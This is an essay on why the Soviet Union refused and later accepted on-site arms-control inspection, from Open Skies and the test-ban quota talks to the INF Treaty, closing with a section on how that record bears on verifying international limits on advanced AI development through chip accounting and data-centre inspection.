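# The Soviet Refusal of On-Site Inspection and Its Reversal as an Analogy for AI Verification

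## Why the Soviet Union refused foreign inspectors, 1946–1979

For about four decades after the Second World War, the Soviet Union rejected most proposals to let foreigners check arms agreements on its territory. This changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. The 1987 INF Treaty, which abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles, put American inspectors at Soviet missile sites. People who want verifiable limits on advanced AI cite this history because it suggests that governments and companies that refuse inspectors today may accept them later.

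Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement is doing what it promised. In an on-site inspection, foreign or independent inspectors visit the place where the restricted activity would happen. A state can also use its own satellites, seismometers and other instruments to monitor from outside the other side's territory, which diplomats call national technical means. American negotiators usually asked for inspection, and Soviet negotiators usually answered that remote monitoring was enough or that inspection should wait until disarmament was under way.

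Access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets useful to a rival. A team that visits a base to confirm the absence of banned missiles, for example, also learns how the base is laid out, and perhaps how to attack it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency-security trade-off. In their formal model, one state might secretly arm, and the other can watch it and respond. For a deal to work, the watching state must have a good enough chance of catching a breach, but must not learn so much that it would gain by breaking the deal and exploiting what it knows. If remote monitoring is likely enough to catch a breach, the two can agree without inspectors. If it isn't, they need a level of access that satisfies both conditions, and sometimes no such level exists.

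Both superpowers worried that inspections would expose their secrets. Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 CIA report which concluded that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but expose more American secrets, and which therefore recommended limits on inspection. American officials also thought their open society already revealed a good deal, so they had more to gain from inspections than the Soviet government did. There is less evidence from inside the Soviet government, and for the early decades Coe and Vaynman rely on its public statements.

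### Before the Cold War

The Soviet Union had itself proposed international inspection in the 1920s, as two Soviet Foreign Ministry officials, Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), recount in *Verification*. In February 1928 it proposed complete disarmament under an international control commission, with retired officers and big shareholders in arms factories barred from the control bodies. When other governments rejected that, it submitted a treaty for partial cuts a month later, which provided for on-site inspection wherever there was a well-founded suspicion of a breach and for permanent monitoring at arms plants. Western states rejected this too, in 1929. Kokeyev and Androsov point out that American directives of the period ruled out any inspection by foreign bodies or individuals.

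The Soviet Union may have risked little by making the offer, because it was weak and could expect the other states to refuse. But those states really were reluctant, for familiar reasons. Coe and Vaynman found that British governments between the wars opposed inspection because it would have revealed how small Britain's military stocks were.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy, including research. The Soviet government objected that the plan was a way to preserve American superiority while American bombs stayed intact, and it proposed a ban on atomic weapons instead.

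### Open Skies

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The proposal became known as Open Skies. Premier Nikolai Bulganin said his government would study it.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, was blunter at the buffet afterwards. According to notes by the American ambassador, Charles Bohlen (1955), *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, the Soviet reaction was "100 percent negative". Khrushchev argued that the flights would merely let each side's intelligence service confirm the fragments it already had, while armaments would stay as they were and might even grow. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov that during the war he would have given a great many rubles for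 good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower meant that the same knowledge in peacetime would reassure both sides against surprise attack, but his example supported Khrushchev's argument about intelligence gathering at least as well.

Khrushchev had a rival plan, which the Soviet government had published on 10 May. It would have put inspectors at fixed control posts. *The West And Soviet To Take New Look At Arms Control* (1955), an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, listed the locations as airports, seaports, main roads and railway junctions. Khrushchev told Eisenhower that the posts were meant to reveal any forward movement of forces. They would have given warning of an invasion while keeping foreigners away from the weapons plants.

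Eisenhower told his advisers a week later what happened next, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records his account. Khrushchev asked him to accept the 10 May plan. Eisenhower said he would if the Soviets accepted his. Khrushchev did not answer and, in Eisenhower's phrase, "ran out". The next day Khrushchev complained about people who make proposals they know the other side will refuse, and Eisenhower looked him in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal."

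Only Eisenhower's side of the exchange is on record there. He had also told Khrushchev that the control posts were impractical because they would need too many inspectors, which weakened his offer. But he suggested to his advisers that they accept some of the Soviet inspection proposals if necessary, so he probably meant the swap seriously. Nobody tested it. The Soviet government repeated its offer of control posts in 1956, and in 1957 it also offered to allow overflights of some 2.8 million square miles of its territory in return for overflights of a similar area of the United States.

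### The reasons Soviet officials gave

Kokeyev and Androsov give a more concrete military reason than the one Khrushchev gave at the buffet. In the 1950s the United States had many times more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, which depended on hiding its small arsenal. Photographs showing the location of Soviet strategic sites would have helped American forces target them, and with so large a lead, the United States might then have been able to carry out a disarming first strike.

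The Soviet government's other main reason for refusing inspectors was that it wanted disarmament first and control second, on the grounds that inspectors who arrived before any weapons had gone would only be collecting intelligence. Western governments wanted a control body in place, and satisfied that it could do its job, before anyone disarmed. Each side's preferred order put the early risk on the other. Khrushchev tried to get round this in 1959 by proposing that all states disarm completely within four years, after which inspectors could go anywhere. In 1961 Soviet and American negotiators agreed a joint statement of principles that promised inspectors unrestricted access "without veto". The promise depended on general and complete disarmament, which never came, so the Soviet government never had to keep it.

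Kokeyev and Androsov also accuse the West of bad faith. They write that Western governments often used Soviet unreadiness on verification as a pretext for dragging out talks in which those governments did not want progress. In their account, the persistent demand for inspectors caused distrust that became a fixed bias. The two officials had reason to prefer this version, since they were defending a new policy and did not want to make the old one look foolish. They concede that some Western demands reflected a real wish for agreements that both sides could check. Their charge also has some support from the American side. When the United States proposed a freeze on strategic weapons in 1964, with inspection of production sites, American officials privately decided that such inspections would not serve American interests.

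### The test-ban talks, 1958–1963

The two governments came closest to agreeing on inspection when they negotiated over nuclear tests. Fallout had alarmed the public, and in 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks on banning all tests. Explosions in the air or the sea were fairly easy to detect from far away, but underground explosions were much harder. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains the reasons in detail.

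Earthquakes and underground explosions both send pressure waves through the Earth, and distant seismometers record them. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground at every station should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground should first move down. In 1958 the experts accepted this "first motion" as their only way of telling the two apart. The method works well for big events, but the first movement from a small one disappears into the background noise of the ground, especially at stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, where the waves arrive weakly. Anyone could also pass off an explosion as an earthquake by switching a few wires in a seismometer, so that it recorded upward movement as downward. Western experts therefore would not rely on stations that the suspected state ran by itself.

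The scientists had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT). On that basis they recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations, which they expected to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Some events would remain unidentified, about 20 a year by Soviet estimates and 100 by American ones. Western delegates wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

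American estimates of what the network could detect then got worse. New tests in October 1958 suggested that it would be reliable only above about 20 kilotons. The physicist Albert Latter calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity might make its signal 300 times weaker. Soviet delegates asked why a country that was serious about a treaty would spend money working out how to cheat on it.

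In February 1960 the United States proposed an inspection quota, a fixed number of inspections that a party may demand each year. It suggested inspecting 30 percent of unidentified events, or about twenty a year in the Soviet Union, which U.S. officials thought was enough to deter cheating. The Soviet government offered three, then withdrew that offer in November 1961 with a draft treaty that did not mention inspection.

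The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 revived the talks. In a letter of 19 December, Khrushchev accepted two or three inspections a year. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, December 28, between Dobrynin and Harriman* (1962), the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman over dinner that agreement was possible because the two sides now differed only over the number of inspections.

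Khrushchev believed he was meeting an American offer, because he understood that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had told Deputy Foreign Minister Vasily Kuznetsov that the United States might accept two to four inspections. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, that this was a large cut from the earlier twelve to twenty, and that he had hoped the Soviet Union would make a similar concession. Kuznetsov later told the Geneva conference that Dean had offered three.

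Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, flatly denied this. By his account, Kuznetsov reminded him in November 1962 that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number of inspections. Dean then explained what "small" meant. One inspection for every five unidentified events gave twelve if the Soviet scientists were right that there were no more than 60 such events a year, and up to twenty if there were 100. Recent research might lower the figure towards eight or ten. Dean was defending himself after the fact, and Kuznetsov's notes might differ, but the word "small" makes an honest misunderstanding easy to imagine. The consequences were bad either way, because Khrushchev thought the Americans had gone back on their word and Kennedy thought the Soviet side had not moved.

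Talks in New York in January 1963 made no further progress. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records that the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, said his country would not let inspectors in eight to ten times a year. By April the United States had lowered its figure to seven. In a joint letter, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve" and suggested a quota spread over several years. The Press' newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (1963) put the quota at 30 inspections over seven years, though the State Department said the ambassadors had not discussed numbers when they met Khrushchev.

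### What the numbers meant

Was it worth losing a treaty over four inspections a year? Suppose that a year brings N unidentified events, that k of them are secret tests, and that inspectors visit n of them at random. The chance that they visit at least one secret test is

1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every visit lands on an earthquake.

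The American proposal of 1960 equated twenty inspections with 30 percent of unidentified events, which implies that the total number of such events, N, was about 67. If N is rounded to 70 and five of the events are secret tests, the probability that three inspections all miss the tests is (65 × 64 × 63) / (70 × 69 × 68), or about 0.80. The inspectors therefore have a 20 percent chance of finding at least one test. With seven inspections the chance is 42 percent. These results depend heavily on N, which the negotiators never settled. The table assumes five secret tests throughout.

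| Unidentified events a year | Source of the figure | 3 inspections | 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Upper American figure, from Dean | 14% | 31% |
| 70 | Rounded from the 1960 proposal in Richards and Zavales | 20% | 42% |
| 60 | Soviet scientists' figure, from Dean | 23% | 47% |
| 15 | Upper American estimate of 1962 for larger events, from Richards and Zavales | 74% | 98% |

Dean's rule of one inspection for every five events makes sense because it keeps the risk to a cheater steady as the number of events grows. Twelve inspections among 60 events and 20 among 100 both give about a 68 percent chance of detection. Under a fixed quota of three inspections, that chance would fall as the number of events rose.

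Three inspections a year would also have been less useful than they seemed. William Foster, who led the American side in New York, pointed out that a government would have to save one until nearly the end of the year in case something happened late. With the remaining two inspections and 70 events, the chance of detection falls to 14 percent. The formula also overstates the chance because it assumes that inspectors who go to the right event find the proof. Foster's team expected to search 700 to 800 square kilometres each time, from low-flying aircraft and on foot, drilling where necessary.

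The last row of the table supports Khrushchev's position. By August 1962 American research had cut the estimate of unidentified events to between 10 and 15 a year above the size that the Americans then equated with about 20 kilotons. Three inspections would have seriously deterred a series of five large tests, but not small tests, which could be hidden among many more small earthquakes. The American objection was therefore sound for small explosions but much weaker for large ones.

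Inspectors would not have chosen events at random. An event too deep for any drill to reach must be an earthquake, and an apparent aftershock of a known earthquake probably is too. Suppose that such clues let inspectors rule out 40 of the 65 earthquakes in the example. They would then choose among 30 events, five of them tests, and three inspections would have a 43 percent chance of finding at least one test, about the same as seven inspections chosen at random. Location was also a clue, which is why Kennedy resisted Khrushchev's suggestion that inspectors visit only earthquake zones. Kennedy wrote that an unexplained tremor where earthquakes hardly ever happen was "a highly suspicious event", and Khrushchev's limit would have kept inspectors from investigating such events.

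Richards and Zavales doubt that the US Senate would have approved a complete test ban, even with an inspection quota that the Soviet government accepted. In July 1963 Khrushchev agreed to a partial ban, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It has no verification provisions, because the parties assumed that national technical means would be enough to monitor compliance.

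Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. American estimates of what seismometers could do proved too pessimistic. In 1959 an American government seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s the accepted figure was about zero. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, without the global network the experts had designed.

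### Satellites and the agreements of the 1970s

Satellites made a similar difference for missiles. Coe and Vaynman compare the failed freeze proposal of 1964 with the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which had much the same aim and produced agreements in 1972. In between, satellite surveillance had improved enough for the American government to rely on it. Satellites could count missile silos, which are large and do not move, so the SALT I agreements and the SALT II treaty of 1979 could do without inspectors. The trade-off still existed, but the negotiators avoided it by choosing weapons that satellites could count.

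Soviet diplomats did accept inspection where it could not harm Soviet interests. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 opens every station on the continent to visits by the other parties, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does the same for stations on the Moon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, so the Soviet Union was exempt. Kokeyev and Androsov admit that their government agreed to verification when nobody was likely to use it soon, when it did not directly affect the nuclear powers, or when national technical means were enough.

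Around 1970 the Soviet Union reached rough nuclear parity with the United States, and the fear of a disarming first strike lost much of its force. Kokeyev and Androsov write that their own side's caution about inspectors had been understandable before parity, but that maintaining it afterwards was "an anachronism" and damaged trust in Soviet disarmament proposals. Parity removes only the argument about American superiority, though. A government with an equal arsenal can still have secrets to protect, and Kokeyev and Androsov say little about what the Soviet armed forces thought.

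Their best evidence that the government could have moved sooner is a treaty it signed in 1976, nine years before Gorbachev took power. The treaty covers underground nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, and Article IV obliges each party to give the other "information and access to sites of explosions". Observers would have visited only announced explosions, so they would not have caught a secret test, and the treaty was still unratified when Kokeyev and Androsov wrote. But the Soviet government had agreed in the treaty to let American observers onto Soviet soil to check a nuclear explosion.

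## How Gorbachev came to accept inspection, 1985–1991

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader on 11 March 1985. The next day Soviet and American negotiators reopened talks in Geneva on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), missiles that could cross much of Europe but not the Atlantic. These talks led to the INF Treaty.

The dispute had begun in 1977, when the Soviet Union started deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of 5,000 kilometres. According to Brookings (2016), NATO decided in 1979 to put 572 American missiles in Western Europe, 108 of them Pershing IIs, and offered to negotiate. In 1981 President Reagan proposed a "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its missiles. The Soviet delegation refused, and walked out of the talks in November 1983 as the first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany.

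### Acceptance in principle, 1986

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. Under his programme, which Kokeyev and Androsov quote, on-site inspections as well as national technical means would check the destruction of weapons, and the Soviet Union was "ready to reach agreement on any other additional verification measures".

The 1986 nuclear abolition plan came from the Soviet General Staff. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace it to Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a small group of military experts and the diplomat Georgy Kornienko, who had a draft ready by the summer of 1985. Gorbachev's biographer Andrei Grachev thought the drafters expected the Americans to refuse and wanted to score propaganda points. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously. In April he asked visiting American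 congressmen why they did not test him by accepting it if they thought it was propaganda.

The first binding commitment was modest. In September 1986, 35 states including the Soviet Union and the United States signed the Stockholm agreement on military activities in Europe. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official American history, describes the terms. A state planning an exercise with more than 17,000 troops had to announce it 42 days ahead. Other states could send four-person teams to inspect, and the host could not refuse, although a state could inspect any given country outside its own alliance only once a year. The United States carried out one of the five inspections in 1987. Inspectors at an exercise saw troops in the field and learned little about missile factories, so the Soviet government risked fairly little by starting there.

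At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered to remove all INF missiles from Europe. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, recalled that Reagan and Gorbachev "were outdoing each other on the subject of verification". But Gorbachev tied the offer to limits on Reagan's planned missile defences, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the summit ended without a deal. The two sides had not worked out the details of inspection either. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988) records that in December Soviet negotiators accepted the principles of verification but were reluctant to discuss how it would work.

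Gorbachev stopped linking an INF treaty to missile defence in February 1987. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a memorandum on 25 February, summarised by the National Security Archive (2019). Yakovlev argued that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan and the American right wing was strong, so the Soviet Union needed to make a major initiative soon if there was to be any agreement before Reagan left office. He added that the initiative would offset bad publicity in Europe from the nuclear tests that the Soviet Union was about to resume. The Politburo agreed the next day, and on 28 February Gorbachev announced that he would sign a separate INF treaty.

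### The American retreat of 1987

The verification plan that the United States presented on 12 March included short-notice visits to declared sites, permanent monitoring of some facilities, and inspections of suspicious undeclared sites. "It's easy to talk about verification," Shultz said that month, "but when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter." American officials told the Los Angeles Times (*Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.*, 1987) that under a reciprocal arrangement, about 200 Soviet inspectors would be stationed at six to fourteen American facilities.

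Later in March the Soviet government announced its own proposals. Savranskaya and Blanton write that these basically introduced the principle of "anytime anywhere" inspection, a right to inspect any suspected site at short notice, whether or not the other side had declared it. They say the offer went well beyond anything the United States was proposing or willing to accept.

The Soviet offer looks less sweeping in the negotiating papers, where each government sought the access that would burden the other more. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the draft treaty that Soviet negotiators presented on 27 April left out inspections of suspect sites, which the American plan already contained. The Soviet draft went further in other respects, for instance by demanding access to test ranges and to American bases in other countries. The agency had an interest in presenting the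 drafts this way, but Kokeyev and Androsov, writing from the Soviet side, agree that the American draft allowed inspection of any suspected facility, while the Soviet draft covered deployment areas and certain other facilities. They add that American negotiators wanted to keep inspectors at the perimeter and exits of monitored facilities, while the Soviet side wanted them inside.

Even so, American officials now had to take seriously that the Soviet government might say yes. In August Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, told reporters that the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American factories was dividing the intelligence agencies and worrying some allies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987) reported that one plan under consideration would have stationed six teams of 100 inspectors in each country and allowed challenge inspections at two hours' notice.

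Reagan gave up the toughest demands later that month. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reported that the CIA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency opposed challenge inspections anywhere Soviet teams might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapon technology. Britain and West Germany did not want Soviet teams near their own sensitive bases. A Pentagon official told Time that the idea of Soviet inspectors in a missile plant run by the contractor Martin Marietta "drove our people up the wall". Neither report quotes a contractor, so the evidence that companies objected is thin.

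Time reported that some hard-liners had supported strict inspection because they expected it to make the Soviet government reject a treaty. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a private group, said that "nobody thought seriously about what the impact on us would be" if Soviet inspectors used the same rights.

The administration also had a better argument for the change. In July Gorbachev had agreed to abolish these missiles worldwide, while earlier plans would have let each side keep 100 warheads outside Europe. A country that keeps some missiles also keeps factories, repair shops and training ranges for them, and inspectors have to count what is there. Under a complete ban, a single missile is a violation. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, in a history written for the Senate committee considering the treaty, says the worldwide ban prompted the change. It adds that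 officials also weighed the benefits of suspect-site inspection against Soviet access to sensitive facilities and private property. But officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times in August called the ban a secondary reason and said the main one was opposition from the intelligence agencies and allies.

Soviet negotiators revived the idea of permanent monitoring in October. They disclosed that the first stage of the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, looked so much like the first stage of the banned SS-20 that an inspector could not easily tell them apart by eye. They therefore proposed that Americans watch the gates of the plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, where workers assembled the SS-25 and had previously assembled the SS-20. In return, the United States accepted Soviet monitoring of a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah.

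### How the INF inspections worked

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads.

Verification began with each government giving the other a list of its missiles, launchers and related equipment as of 1 November 1987, with their locations, photographs and site diagrams. Each government kept its list up to date, and inspectors then checked that the lists were accurate.

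| Inspection | What the inspectors checked | When |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Whether the declared items were where the lists put them | 1 July to 29 August 1988 |
| Elimination | Whether the owner destroyed missiles and launchers by the agreed methods | During the three-year elimination period |
| Close-out | Whether a base or support facility had really stopped all banned activity | Within 60 days of its scheduled closure |
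| Short-notice | Whether numbers matched the latest lists, and whether missiles had returned to closed sites | For 13 years, within a yearly quota |
| Permanent monitoring | Whether banned missiles were leaving the Votkinsk or Magna plant | For up to 13 years |

Harahan counts 130 Soviet sites open to baseline inspection under the INF Treaty, including some in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and 31 American sites, including bases in five Western European countries. The treaty allowed more than 340 inspections in all in its first full year, compared with the five that took place under the Stockholm agreement in 1987.

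Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes how a short-notice inspection worked. The inspecting government gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team of up to ten people would land at an agreed airport, without saying where it would go next. Between four and 24 hours after landing, the team named a site. The host then had one hour to stop missiles and equipment from leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there. The inspectors had 24 hours to search it.

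The inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container big enough to hide a banned item, and could station people at the exits. To protect secrets, the rules let them examine and measure missiles only from the outside, and only the host's escorts could take photographs, using the inspectors' cameras. The inspectors recorded what they had counted, and the governments decided whether it amounted to a breach. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Soviet negotiators had at first objected to short-notice inspections and wanted inspectors only to count what the host showed them.

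The inspection quota was 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. The total for each side was therefore

3 × 20 + 5 × 15 + 5 × 10 = 185

which matches the figure that Kokeyev and Androsov give. Suppose the Soviet government had kept banned missiles at one of the 130 listed sites, and American teams had picked sites at random. They would have had about a 15 percent chance of visiting the right one in the first year (20 out of 130) and about a 78 percent chance over all 13 years. Intelligence about where to look would have improved those odds. But if the missiles had been at a site that was never on the list, the chance would have been zero, because short-notice inspectors could visit only listed sites.

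In the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the CIA acknowledged that the treaty did not guarantee that the Soviet Union could not hide a missile somewhere. Thomas Halsted, a former official of the American arms control agency, thought that inspection was oversold. He argued in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* that satellites would have to supply the grounds for any challenge inspection, and that if inspectors found nothing, Washington might still suspect that the evidence had been moved. He thought the real safeguard was that the Soviets had no motive to cheat, since the permitted SS-25 could hit every target the SS-20 had been aimed at.

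At Votkinsk and Magna, up to 30 resident inspectors watched the gates around the clock. They could take images through the walls of every missile canister that came out and have eight canisters a year opened at one end to measure the stage inside. Up to six times a year, the United States could also ask the Soviet Union to open the garage roofs at an SS-25 base and leave the missiles in the open, so that satellites could check that none of them was an SS-20.

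By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

### The seismologists in Kazakhstan

While diplomats argued about missiles, scientists had been testing inspection on the older problem of nuclear explosions. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismometers around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and American and Soviet scientists began recording there in July. The Soviet Union had suspended its own tests, so the instruments recorded earthquakes and background noise rather than Soviet explosions. From these recordings, seismologists learned how well stations close to the site could detect small events. The project also showed that American scientists could work near one of the most secret places in the Soviet Union without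 causing a scandal.

In 1988 the two governments ran the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The American method, which Soviet officials had long resisted, used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast it does so shows how powerful the explosion is. The method requires people and equipment far closer to a weapon test than seismology does.

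Kokeyev and Androsov call the scientists' work a forerunner of the official experiment and say that it helped the debate over monitoring a test ban. The official experiment helped negotiators settle new verification rules for the 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions and for a 1974 treaty that limited weapon tests to 150 kilotons. Both treaties came into force in December 1990.

### Which explanations fit the dates

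Historians and officials have offered several reasons why the Soviet government changed its mind, and the dates help to distinguish between them. The government accepted on-site inspection in principle in January 1986, signed a first agreement that September, and accepted inspectors at missile sites in 1987.

The Soviet Union reached military parity with the United States around 1970 but kept refusing most inspections for another fifteen years, so parity did not trigger the change. It may still have been necessary, because it eased the old Soviet fear of a disarming first strike.

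The economic burden of the arms race mattered to Gorbachev, but it led him to accept inspection only indirectly. He wanted arms cuts, and the United States would not agree to them without inspection. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary on 18 January 1986 that reviving the country meant freeing it from that burden. The burden alone does not explain the change, because it was already heavy under Leonid Brezhnev, who did not open Soviet missile bases to inspectors, and inspections themselves don't save money.

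The American agency credits Western pressure, specifically American persistence and NATO's unity in deploying its missiles. This explains the Soviet return to the talks fairly well, since the Soviet side signalled its readiness in late 1984, about a year after the Pershing IIs began to arrive and before Gorbachev took power. It explains the acceptance of inspectors less well, because Konstantin Chernenko's government returned without changing its position on inspection. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, believed that "Reagan's belligerence backfired" and hardened his government's position. Dobrynin had spent his career working for better relations and was hardly neutral, but the Soviet walkout from the talks in 1983 supports his view.

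Moscow had a strong reason to want this particular treaty because it removed the Pershing II missile. Soviet officials believed the missile could reach Moscow from West Germany and kill the leadership with very little warning, although American officials said its range was too short. Gorbachev called it "a gun pressed to our temple". Savranskaya and Blanton think this was why the Soviet military supported a treaty that required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Yet the Soviet government also accepted inspection of military exercises in 1986 and let foreigners measure a nuclear explosion in 1988, and neither step removed any Pershings.

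The scientific contacts came too late to explain the first step, because the Kazakhstan stations opened six months after Gorbachev's January programme, but they may well have made later steps easier. Two Soviet scientists who advised Gorbachev, Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, also helped persuade him that he could stop holding up an INF treaty over Reagan's missile defences, which they did not believe would work.

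Gorbachev dismissed military opponents later still. On 28 May 1987 Mathias Rust, a young West German amateur pilot, flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace his defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, with the more loyal Dmitry Yazov. The Soviet side had presented its draft treaty, which included on-site inspections, a month earlier. Sokolov had supported a separate INF treaty at the Politburo meeting in February. He did call it a "state crime" when Gorbachev agreed in April to give up the Oka, a new short-range missile that the military thought the treaty should not cover. His removal made it easier to finish the treaty, but there is little sign that he was fired for opposing inspectors.

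The remaining explanation is the new leadership, which fits the timing best. Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and accepted inspection ten months later. His willingness to act was newer than his ideas. Savranskaya and Blanton show that General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 had already concluded that a nuclear war in Europe would destroy any army trying to advance through it. Party doctrine required plans that ended in victory, so this conclusion stayed among the planners, and three ailing leaders in a row did not act on it. Gorbachev promoted people who wanted change and took up a plan the General Staff itself had written, which made it awkward for the military to object.

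Most likely, parity had made inspection less dangerous, the economy and the Pershing IIs gave Moscow reasons to want a treaty, and a new leader was willing to let inspectors in to get one. The military's part is the least certain because the General Staff's archives remain closed.

### How long the openness lasted

The inspections continued after the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, after 13 years. The missile ban had no end date, but after 2001 the treaty no longer gave either side the right to inspect. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. In October 2018 the United States announced that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

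Inspections of long-range weapons continued under other treaties. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, signed in July 1991, built on the INF procedures and ran until 2009. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments suspended these in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no treaty that allowed them to inspect each other's nuclear forces.

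## The United States, China and the inspection of AI, 2023–2026

By the time New START expired, researchers had spent nearly three years asking whether inspections like those in the nuclear treaties could work for advanced AI. American and Chinese companies build the most capable models, so a serious agreement would have to satisfy both countries' governments. In 2026 the two governments agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they announced no agreement on inspections.

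### What an inspector could check

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a town. Buildings and power lines on that scale show up in satellite images. The chips are also fairly easy to trace from the manufacturer, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose that auditors compare the leading chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips declared at known projects, using satellite images and electricity use as a further check. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation.

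The count would have to be accurate. Suppose that 10 million advanced chips exist and that an agreement covers training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations. Suppose also that each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and averages 40 percent of that speed. If auditors can't account for 1 percent of the chips, the missing 100,000 could complete such a run in

10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds

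or about 29 days. That many chips would probably need more than 100 megawatts of power, though, so satellite images and electricity records would help auditors find them.

An inspector outside the building learns much less about the work going on inside. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can copy them like any other file. The algorithms exist as code and in the memories of staff. A hall of chips looks the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. To learn the purpose of a computation, inspectors need logs, code or conversations with staff, or else hardware that keeps a trustworthy record. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes chips that could use cryptography to show, without disclosing the training process, how an operator had used them.

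### How the Soviet comparison entered the debate

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker reviewed the technical and political record of verification in three types of nuclear agreement. Baker concluded that governments could reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty to a level that nuclear arms control had managed, but only with substantial preparation. Researchers would need to develop ways of checking chips that protected the owner's secrets at an acceptable price. Governments would need an initial verification system, even an incomplete one, with powers and precedents that they could extend quickly once the political will existed. The Soviet record offers some support for starting small, since Moscow accepted a handful of inspections at military exercises before it opened its missile sites.

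In 2025 Haydn Belfield proposed narrow inspections of data centres and cited the Soviet objections to foreign inspectors. Those objections are a good argument for narrow inspections, because Soviet officials expected inspectors to gather intelligence, and an inspector who may only examine chips has fewer chances to do so than one who may read the code. The INF negotiators made a similar choice when they let inspectors measure missiles only from the outside.

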